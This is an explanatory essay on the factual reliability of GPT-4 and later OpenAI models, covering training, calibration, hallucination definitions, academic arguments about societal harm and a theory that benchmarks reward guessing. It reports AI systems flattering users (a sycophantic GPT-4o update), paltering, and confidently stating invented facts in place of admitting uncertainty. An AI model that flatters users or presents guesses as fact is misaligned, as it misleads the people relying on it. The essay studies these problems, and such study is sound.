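# How far GPT-4 and its successors can be trusted on facts, and what their errors mean for society

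## GPT-4 and the words used to judge its answers

GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that takes in text, or text and images, and replies in text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, through its chat assistant, ChatGPT, and to firms that wanted to build it into their own products. Many of its answers were correct. Some were false but worded just as confidently, and some answered a slightly different question from the one the person had in mind. People have argued ever since about whether such answers endanger a society that comes to depend on them or are a nuisance that users learn to allow for and engineers gradually reduce. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4, but the argument continues, and much of the research that people still cite concerns either GPT-4 or one of two later models with nearly the same name.

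### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in passages from the internet and from licensed collections. At each point in a passage, the model assigned a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training on an enormous amount of text this way stores a good deal of knowledge in the parameters, because knowledge helps prediction. For example, a model that has stored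 "Canberra" is better at continuing "The capital of Australia is". But the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

A pretrained model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, and for GPT-4 the main method was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the standard method, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains on those. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answers prompts over many rounds, and training adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI added a further reward from GPT-4 itself, which graded outputs against written rubrics,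 for instance on whether a refusal was in the desired style.

RLHF rewards predicted approval. Approval overlaps with truth, but a rater who does not know the answer can only reward what looks right. The same problem affects one of OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Raters saw both models' replies to 5,214 prompts from users and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them. OpenAI had asked the raters to judge whether a reply was what the user would have wanted, so the result is good evidence of usefulness but only indirect evidence of accuracy.

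GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Most of its ability in exams came from pretraining, and the versions before and after RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Most of its pretraining data ended in September 2021, so it generally lacked later news. Assistants now get round that limit with *retrieval*, which means fetching documents, often by web search, for the model to use in its answer. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or the details of its training method, so outside researchers mostly had to study it through its answers.

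### One name, several models

Studies often report testing "ChatGPT", a product whose underlying model OpenAI has changed many times. Three of those models share the GPT-4 name. Their release dates come from the tracking site endoflife.date, and most of their retirement dates come from OpenAI's notices. The last column covers the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

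| Model | Release | Removal from ChatGPT | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 26 March 2026 (original version); 23 October 2026 (June 2023 version) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | no separate notice | 23 October 2026 (last version) |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 23 October 2026 (first version); 14 January 2027 (last two versions) |

Even the model name shown in ChatGPT may be misleading. In *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant maintains that the "GPT-4" option in ChatGPT's menu had been GPT-4 Turbo since November 2023. This is only one user's claim, but it is a reason to be wary of any 2024 paper whose method section identifies the model only by its name in the menu.

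GPT-4o is even harder to identify precisely, because OpenAI changed it repeatedly under one name. After an update in August 2024, OpenAI told users that people tended to prefer the new version but admitted that it could not yet explain how the responses differed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2025 the company extended the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. In April 2025 it reversed an update that had made the model too prone to *sycophancy*, the technical term for agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers who used the API could at least name a dated version, and others could repeat their work for as long as that version was available.

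According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told developers on 22 April 2026 that it would shut GPT-4 down in the API on 23 October, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) later reported that it had done so. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and said when announcing the change that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). The last two API versions of GPT-4o are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a small current model, in their place.

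OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute for GPT-4, but that model is now due to be retired from ChatGPT too, as Blake (2026) reported in late November in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Since October, people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans have had GPT-6 Luna, while the more expensive plans moved to GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). The more expensive plans began to receive a version of GPT-6.2 Sol on 23 November (Schock, 2026, *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*). An error rate measured on GPT-4 is therefore a historical figure and doesn't describe what ChatGPT does today.

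### What the terms mean

*Factuality* is the agreement of a statement with what people can verify about the world. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is factual, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is not. *Faithfulness* is the agreement of an answer with the document or instructions that the model received. If a model is asked to summarize a travel brochure that wrongly names Sydney as the capital, a summary that repeats the claim is faithful but not factual. Silently changing Sydney to Canberra would make the summary factual but no longer faithful. The request may not make clear which summary the person wanted. An *underspecified request* leaves out something the right answer depends on, as when a parent asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller without mentioning that it is for a child.

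A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a complete reference, with volume and page numbers, to an article that nobody wrote. Authors also use the word more loosely. In 2023, OpenAI applied it to content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", and separated open-domain hallucinations (false claims about the world) from closed-domain ones (material added to a text the model was supposed to stick to). Waldo and Boussard (2024), in *GPTs and Hallucination*, also count realistic-looking responses that are inconsistent with the prompt. OpenAI acknowledged that the term may suggest a humanlike mind but kept it, and it remains in common use.

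The loose usage matters most in percentages. An *error rate* is the share of all questions answered wrongly. A *hallucination rate* may be a share of questions, of attempted answers, or of individual claims within answers. In an October 2025 addendum on GPT-5, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 0.46 and a hallucination rate of 0.49 for one version of the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If both figures are shares of all questions, about 5% of questions got neither a right answer nor a hallucinated one. If the hallucination rate is instead a share of attempted answers, the model left about 10% of questions unattempted.

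*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A model is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The confidence may be stated in words or be the probability the model assigns internally to its answer. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If it is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and markedly less so after post-training. *Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" when asked for an obscure official's birthday. It differs from refusing a request for bomb-making instructions, where the model may well have the answer.

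*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which relying on a system is justified. It depends on the system's accuracy, whether it signals its uncertainty, and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a hospital pharmacy tries two assistants on the same 1,000 questions about drug interactions. Assistant A answers them all and gets 980 right, but its 20 wrong answers read like the rest. Assistant B answers 850, gets 848 of those right, and responds "I don't know" to the other 150. A is more accurate over all the questions, at 98% against 84.8%. But a pharmacist using A can't tell which 20 answers are wrong, and must either check all 1,000 or let the mistakes through. A pharmacist using B looks up the 150 unanswered questions and lets two mistakes through.

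Which assistant is better depends on the stakes. Let a check cost c and an uncaught error cost L, and assume that a check always finds the right answer. Using A unchecked costs 20L, checking everything costs 1,000c, and using B and checking the questions it declines costs 150c + 2L. B is cheapest when an error costs between roughly 8 and 425 times as much as a check. Below that range, as in a pub quiz, A is fine unchecked. Above it, the pharmacist should check everything, whichever assistant is available. B can be useful even if it would have answered most of the declined questions correctly. If B would have made 20 mistakes by answering everything, as A did, then it would have got only 18 of the 150 declined questions wrong. B's advantage comes from declining the riskier questions. If it had declined 150 at random, about 17 mistakes would have remained among its other answers, and it would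 not have been cheaper than both alternatives at any stakes.

Using A is also an unreliable way to discover its weakness. Someone who spot-checks 50 of its answers has a better than one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes.

### What OpenAI warned of in 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it described the model in its technical report as "not fully reliable", noted that it could be confidently wrong, and urged great care in high-stakes uses. Depending on the case, that might mean human review, adding context to the question, or avoiding such uses altogether. GPT-4 still hallucinated less than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests.

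In the accompanying system card, a document about the model's risks, OpenAI said it thought GPT-4's false statements were more believable because it wrote more coherently than earlier models. Readers might be persuaded by its authoritative tone or by the accurate details around a mistake. OpenAI also warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because people who find a model right on subjects they know will trust it on subjects they don't.

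OpenAI used the word *overreliance* for accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. Users might stop watching for errors, supervise the model too little for the task, or use it in fields where they could not recognise a mistake. The company expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and more widely used. It also suspected that GPT-4's tendency to hedge, intended as a precaution, could backfire. Some early studies suggested that users came to trust the model because it sounded cautious, and they might also pay less attention to its caveats over time. Caveats help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 did not always admit its limits accurately.

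These were forecasts more than findings. OpenAI gave no figures for the early studies and said it had cherry-picked the system card's examples to illustrate particular risks, so the card doesn't show how common overreliance was in 2023. The basic advice has lasted, though. In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, still recommended using the chatbot as a "second opinion" and not a main source of information, according to LatestLY's account of an interview with The Verge.

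### Kinds of evidence

Whether OpenAI's worries were justified depends partly on what counts as evidence. A theoretical argument explains how training leads to errors. It applies to every model that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show how many mistakes people encounter in practice. In a controlled test, researchers put chosen questions to a known model and grade the answers. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access look for factual errors. Such tests are good for comparing models, but the error rate depends on the questions and the grader, and Schock reports OpenAI's concession that its GPT-6.2 tests do not show how often errors occur in everyday use. An audit tests the assistant as the public gets it, including web search. This is closer to ordinary use, but the auditors usually cannot control which version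 of the model replies. Studies of readers measure what people do with an answer, such as whether they notice a planted mistake. A case report, like the one Waldo and Boussard cite of a lawyer who relied on case citations that ChatGPT had invented, proves that a harm can happen but not how often it does, because people don't report the occasions when the citations were real.

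## The argument that unreliable answers endanger society

OpenAI's warnings in 2023 mostly concerned the individual user who trusts an answer too readily. Several groups of academics have made a larger claim, that unreliable answers damage society as a whole. They phrase it differently, but most of their reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models state falsehoods at a rate that matters.
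2. Readers cannot tell which statements are false.
3. Models often misjudge what people want or need, so even a true answer can mislead.
4. So many people use the same few models that errors recur across a large population.
5. Therefore the harm is collective, and exceeds the sum of the individual mistakes.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. If a million people make the same mistake, the total harm might be no more than the sum of a million small, separate harms. The argument also needs a reason why a shared error is worse than scattered ones, and the published versions differ on that reason.

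### Three published versions

Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe features of chatbots that make falsehoods hard to catch. OpenAI has also warned about two of them, a confident tone and the halo effect, in which users who trust a chatbot on one subject come to trust it on others. Chatbots also often give no sources. The most important feature for society is that conversations with chatbots are private. Fact-checkers eventually notice a false story that spreads on social media and can rebut it in public, but they don't see the false answer a chatbot gives one person, mixed in with true statements. These points support premises 1 and 2, but Augenstein and colleagues don't estimate how much harm results, and they worry more about deliberate misuse, such as scams and fake news sites, than about unintended errors.

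In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are mainly concerned with honest mistakes, particularly small ones. They call a model's reply to a factual prompt *careless speech* if it is in a form that an average user would reasonably take as truthful and has at least one of seven defects: false or invented facts, reliance on a single viewpoint, missing context, no signal of uncertainty, no sources when the user asked for them, references that don't come from the text they cite, or an inaccurate summary of a real document.

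Careless speech is a much wider category than hallucination. A survey of philosophy that covers only Western thinkers can count as careless speech even if every sentence in it is true. Wachter and colleagues defined the term broadly on purpose, because they think subtle errors and oversimplifications, which only an expert would spot, do more damage than blatant inventions. But the broad definition also makes careless speech hard to count, and they accept that people can justifiably disagree about whether a given answer is an example.

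Careless speech misinforms individuals immediately and harms society more slowly. Models tend to repeat the most common accounts in their training data, so minority views and disputed points gradually disappear. People also publish what models write, and later models train on it. To show how this could happen, Wachter and colleagues point to the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up words one at a time and keeping English sentence structure, and few readers checked. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for an answer in Scots in January 2024, it replied in what was essentially accented English. The example is good evidence that errors can pass from a reference work into a model, although in this case a person introduced the errors without any help from AI.

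Wachter and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies that provide general-purpose models to minimise careless speech. Existing rules mostly deal with acute harms, such as defamation, or require truthfulness in particular sectors. Under the proposal, according to a University of Oxford press release (2024), companies would disclose their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers.

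The third version comes from three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is *bullshit* in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. The philosophers call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about his or her aims, and "soft" if not. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at convincing, humanlike text. The three are more tentative about hard bullshit, which depends on controversial views about whether a program can intend anything.

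On this account, a correct answer is bullshit too, because it is produced in the same way as a false one. Even the answers of a chatbot that was right 99.9% of the time would be bullshit, so the account doesn't support premise 1. Hicks and his co-authors are more interested in the effects of the word "hallucination", which they think suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They think policymakers who accept this picture will expect the wrong remedies to work. Like Frankfurt, they also worry that people who get used to indifference to truth stop respecting the difference between true and false. Wachter and colleagues accept only part of this. They say that developers train their models partly for accuracy, so the output of a commercial assistant isn't purely bullshit.

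### Whether a program can be indifferent

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an online essay, objects to the bullshit account on the grounds that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents, and a program can't be indifferent to truth because it can't care about anything. Hicks and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They admit that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and that nobody would call a rock a bullshitter, but a rock doesn't produce meaningful sentences that look like assertions. This justifies the label, but if indifference is only the absence of an intention, it describes how a sentence came about and gives little indication of how likely the sentence is to be true. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the account altogether. He argues that it has implausible implications, and that in education, the setting he examines, the rhetoric hinders sensible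 efforts to reduce harm.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index intended to measure models' indifference to truth, and also tested for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Its new test had 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. In the study, RLHF made the problem significantly worse. If training changes how indifferent a model is, the fact that it predicts text isn't enough to show that it is indifferent, and developers may be able to reduce the indifference.

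The argument that unreliable answers endanger society doesn't depend on the label. A hospital that relies on a faulty thermometer will get its patients' temperatures wrong, even though the thermometer has no attitude to truth.

### Errors compared with what?

Premise 1 depends on what someone would have used instead of the chatbot, since people, newspapers and search engines also make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a medicine and 980 get a correct answer. If they would otherwise have asked a pharmacist who gets 995 right, the chatbot has led to 15 more errors. If they would otherwise have guessed, and 700 would have guessed correctly, it has led to 280 fewer. Augenstein and colleagues warn that many people can get health advice more easily from a chatbot than from a doctor, but this easy access is also the main benefit.

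Error rates don't measure what the user sees alongside the answer, though. A search engine lists sources that may disagree, and *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that a chatbot merges searching, judging and summarising into a single step, so the user never sees the disagreement. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because assistants now often search the web and link to what they find. But an answer with links can still be false. In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Bing, which then ran on GPT-4, why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, though he never had been. Bing invented a scandal and cited a real *Financial Times* article about the recent troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

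In the earlier pharmacy example, Assistant B declined 150 questions, 132 of which it would have answered correctly. A legal duty that pushed companies towards more abstention would also deprive users of correct answers, and this would mostly hurt people with nobody else to ask.

### Readers and their requests

Premise 2 is too strong as stated, and a weaker premise would be enough for the argument. Let *e* be the share of a model's statements that are false and *a* the share of those false statements that readers accept. Then 1,000 statements produce 1,000 × *e* × *a* false beliefs. With *e* at 2%, that is 18 if readers accept 90% of the false statements and 6 if they accept 30%. General scepticism doesn't solve the problem, because readers who doubt every statement also lose the benefit of the true ones, so they need to doubt false statements more than true ones.

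People routinely discount gossip and tabloids, so they can probably discount chatbots to some extent too. But they normally rely on cues such as clumsy prose, hesitation or a dubious publisher, and a chatbot's false statements come in the same prose and from the same source as its true ones. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces checking. It would take experiments to show how often this happens to readers.

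Premise 3 gets less attention in this literature. Wachter and colleagues come closest, since missing context is one of their seven defects. The natural objection, that people can fix a misunderstanding by asking again, holds only when they can see the mismatch. Someone who asks for a restaurant in Paris, Texas, and gets one in France will notice. But the parent in the earlier painkiller example may get an accurate figure for adults, with nothing in the reply to show that it answers the wrong question.

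### Whether the errors spread

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Misinformation was already easy to produce and plentiful, they say, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, active group consumes most of it, seeking it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan, so extra supply changes little. Better fakes wouldn't change much either, because reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies.

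These are good arguments about propaganda, but they apply poorly to honest mistakes. When a chatbot gives someone the wrong drug dose, that person was asking for the truth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* extends the arguments to the 2024 elections and has the same limit. Personal and social factors may well outweigh AI content when people vote, but we can learn little from that about drug doses.

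Simon and colleagues set accidental errors aside as outside their scope and too dependent on fast-changing models. They also see no clear way for well-intentioned users' mistakes to spread and create a significant social risk. This second point is the more serious challenge to premise 4. One answer is that an error needn't pass from person to person if a model gives it separately to everyone who asks.

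Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and Wachter and colleagues note that an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. Shared errors are worse than scattered ones here, because the attack is worthwhile only if the same name keeps coming up. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that this often happens in the programming language Rust, where 55% of the invented code modules appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other invented items.

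### A million people and one adviser

Suppose a million people ask the same question. In one case, they all consult a single system that gives everyone the same answer and has a 2% chance of being wrong. In the other, each person consults a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 2% chance of being wrong.

| | One shared system | Independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong answers | 20,000 | 20,000 |
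| Standard deviation | 140,000 | 140 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 98% | about 10^−8,774 |
| Chance that everybody is wrong | 2% | about 10^−1,698,970 |

The last figure in the second column is 0.02 multiplied by itself a million times. The chance that everybody shares the *same* error is even lower, because independent advisers would also have to give the same wrong answer.

Whether the shared system is more dangerous depends on how harm grows with the number of people who are wrong. If each wrong answer does the same damage, the expected harm is equal and premise 5 fails. If harm grows with the square of that number, the shared system is about 50 times worse. Harm might grow this way if people normally correct each other. When 2% of patients have a false belief about a drug, a relative or pharmacist can correct them, but not if the relative and pharmacist asked the same system. Harm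 could also grow more slowly than the number of people who are wrong, because a mistake that affects a million people is easier to notice and the company can fix it once for everybody.

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgements would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates,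 so not every rejection was an error, but the simulation shows that the overall outcome can differ greatly even when each firm interviews the same share of applicants.

Both columns of the table are idealised. One model doesn't give everyone the same answer, since its replies vary with the wording and with chance. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, N forecasters are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies to only about 1.5.

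Human advisers aren't independent either, because they read the same textbooks and newspapers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, even an enormous crowd would be worth only about 3 to 10 independent people, which is still better than 1.5 but far short of a million.

Switching to a competitor's model helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make similar errors. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This measure overstates the similarity, since two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice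 questions, the models did so 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models made more similar errors.

How often all models fail on the same question depends heavily on the questions asked. Of the 2,925 questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), 1,489 were missed by at least one of eight model settings, but only 10 were missed by all eight. In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models failed on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. It is also unclear whether newer models' errors overlap more or less. *HalluScore* (2026) found that GPT-5 hallucinated on fewer questions than other models and that its hallucinations overlapped less with theirs. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, although the two studies measured different kinds of overlap.

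### What evidence would settle it

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical. Premise 1 is mostly empirical, but deciding what rate "matters" also requires judging the stakes. Premise 5 is an inference that depends on an empirical assumption about how harm grows. The claim that ChatGPT produces bullshit is largely conceptual, and no error rate would refute it.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
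|---|---|---|
| 1. Falsehoods at a rate that matters | Assistants make more errors, or costlier ones, than the sources people would otherwise use | Assistants do as well or better on the same questions |
| 2. Readers cannot tell | Readers accept false answers nearly as often as true ones | Readers doubt or check false answers much more often |
| 3. Models misjudge needs | Ordinary, incomplete requests often get unsuitable answers, and users don't notice | Models ask for the missing detail, or users spot the mismatch |
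| 4. Errors recur across many people | Different users get the same false answer and act on it or repeat it | Errors vary from user to user, or go no further |
| 5. Collective harm exceeds the sum | Harm per person rises with the number who share an error | Harm per person stays level, or falls because people fix shared errors sooner |

The last two rows are the hardest to test, because there is no comparable society without chatbots. Spiro made one attempt, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the language models, but a general movement towards the truth accounted for the shift, and any remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also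 had little reason to copy the models, which were less accurate than they were. The "after" forecasts were the first recorded from February 2023, two months after the launch, so the study couldn't have detected an influence that takes years to build.

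## Theory: why models state falsehoods with confidence

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that models state falsehoods because of training and testing methods that most developers share. They argue that pretraining produces some false statements even if everything in the training data is true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. If the cause is instead isolated defects, engineers should be able to remove them, and premise 1 will become less true with each release.

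"PGGB" stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Asked in November 2025 what the letters meant, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A theory of hallucination has to explain both why a model produces such phrases and why it doesn't produce "I don't know" instead.

### From judging statements to producing them

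Kalai and colleagues begin their mathematical argument with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which is easier than writing. In the test they imagine, half the items are valid statements, which appear in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are plausible false statements, picked at random with equal probability. Any language model can take this "Is it valid?" test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible false statements, a probability above 1/|E| counts as "valid", and anything lower counts as "error".

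Their first theorem links a model's results on this test to the errors in its own writing:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own statements that are false.
- err_iiv is the share of items that the model misjudges in the "Is it valid?" test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
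- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. They make up a certain share of the model's output and a certain share of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

So a model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones must produce false statements, unless one of the two correction terms is large.

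The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a false statement appears in the test with how often the model produces it. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model wrongly accepts one only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces that statement more than twice as often as the test contains it. True statements that the model wrongly rejects lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements the same total share of its output as they have in the training text. True statements can fill only a little of that share, because each gets at most 1/|E|, and false statements fill the rest.

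For example, take the 365 possible claims about one woman's birthday, and suppose the training data leaves out the date. With no evidence for any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It gets the false half of the test right and the true half wrong, for a misclassification rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model would name a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

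Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know". This counts as a valid response, so the model makes no errors. People who write about the woman's birthday always give a date, so "I don't know" makes up all of the model's output and none of the training text. The theorem permits the absence of errors because δ is then 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but its output then no longer resembles the text it trained on.

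Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a pretrained model because pretraining minimises a −log p penalty. If the high-probability statements as a group had too large or too small a share of the total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up slightly would reduce that penalty.

### Birthdays, capitals and references

A model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound. It depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

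The model may still get those particular birthdays right, since it could have memorised them. Facts seen once matter because their share is a good estimate of how often a new fact will be one that the data didn't contain, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who come up only once, roughly one in five further mentions would concern someone who hadn't come up at all. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training can't depend on a date that is missing from the data. The result would be the same if someone drew the date at random after training had finished, so no algorithm can do better than chance at guessing it.

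The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts three terms from the singleton rate: 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the first two terms are about half a percentage point each, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 19%, minus any miscalibration. With only 10,000 examples, the second term alone is about 90 percentage points, and the bound guarantees nothing. The error rate weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so Einstein's birthday counts for far more than that of someone with a single obituary.

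The training data repeat nearly all country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound doesn't force any errors. This doesn't guarantee correct answers, but in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

Academic references fit this explanation less well. Publications are usually mentioned several times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain letter-counting mistakes similarly. Models process text as tokens, not letters, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted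 one D.

These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because the singleton rate explains a high error rate on one-off facts and a poor model explains a high error rate on well-documented ones. The bound for arbitrary facts is easier to test. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

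### What GPT-4's calibration plots show

Both bounds are informative only if δ is small, and the best-known evidence on whether it is comes from GPT-4. OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It grouped the options A to D by the probability that GPT-4 gave them and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. Before post-training, the points lay close to the diagonal that represents perfect calibration, but afterwards they were much further from it.

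The first plot supports the assumption that pretraining produces calibrated models, but the second suggests that the assumption fails for the post-trained model used in ChatGPT. The birthday bound therefore applies to the pretrained version of GPT-4, which the public never had.

The calibration plots do not show that post-training made GPT-4 less truthful. GPT-4 improved considerably after RLHF on TruthfulQA, a test built around tempting false answers such as common sayings. A model must be miscalibrated to avoid errors on unlearnable facts, but an overconfident model is also miscalibrated, so a poor plot may reflect either more caution or less. The plots also cover questions with four fixed options and no way to abstain, and they use the model's internal probabilities, which may not match the confidence of its prose. Finally, the plots cover the whole range of confidence, while δ measures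 calibration at a single threshold.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it has little relevant information. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, an answer earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

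"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, illustrates the effect by comparing two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The *Nature* article reports a separate run of the comparison, with somewhat different results. The last column shows the score after subtracting one point for each error.

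| Source | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| Kalai and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| Kalai and colleagues | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

The older o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in both runs, but in OpenAI's run it gets only two more questions right per hundred and 49 more wrong. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, and it leads with any penalty above about 0.04 points in that run and 0.08 in the second. Its lower accuracy seems to come from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer, because when both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

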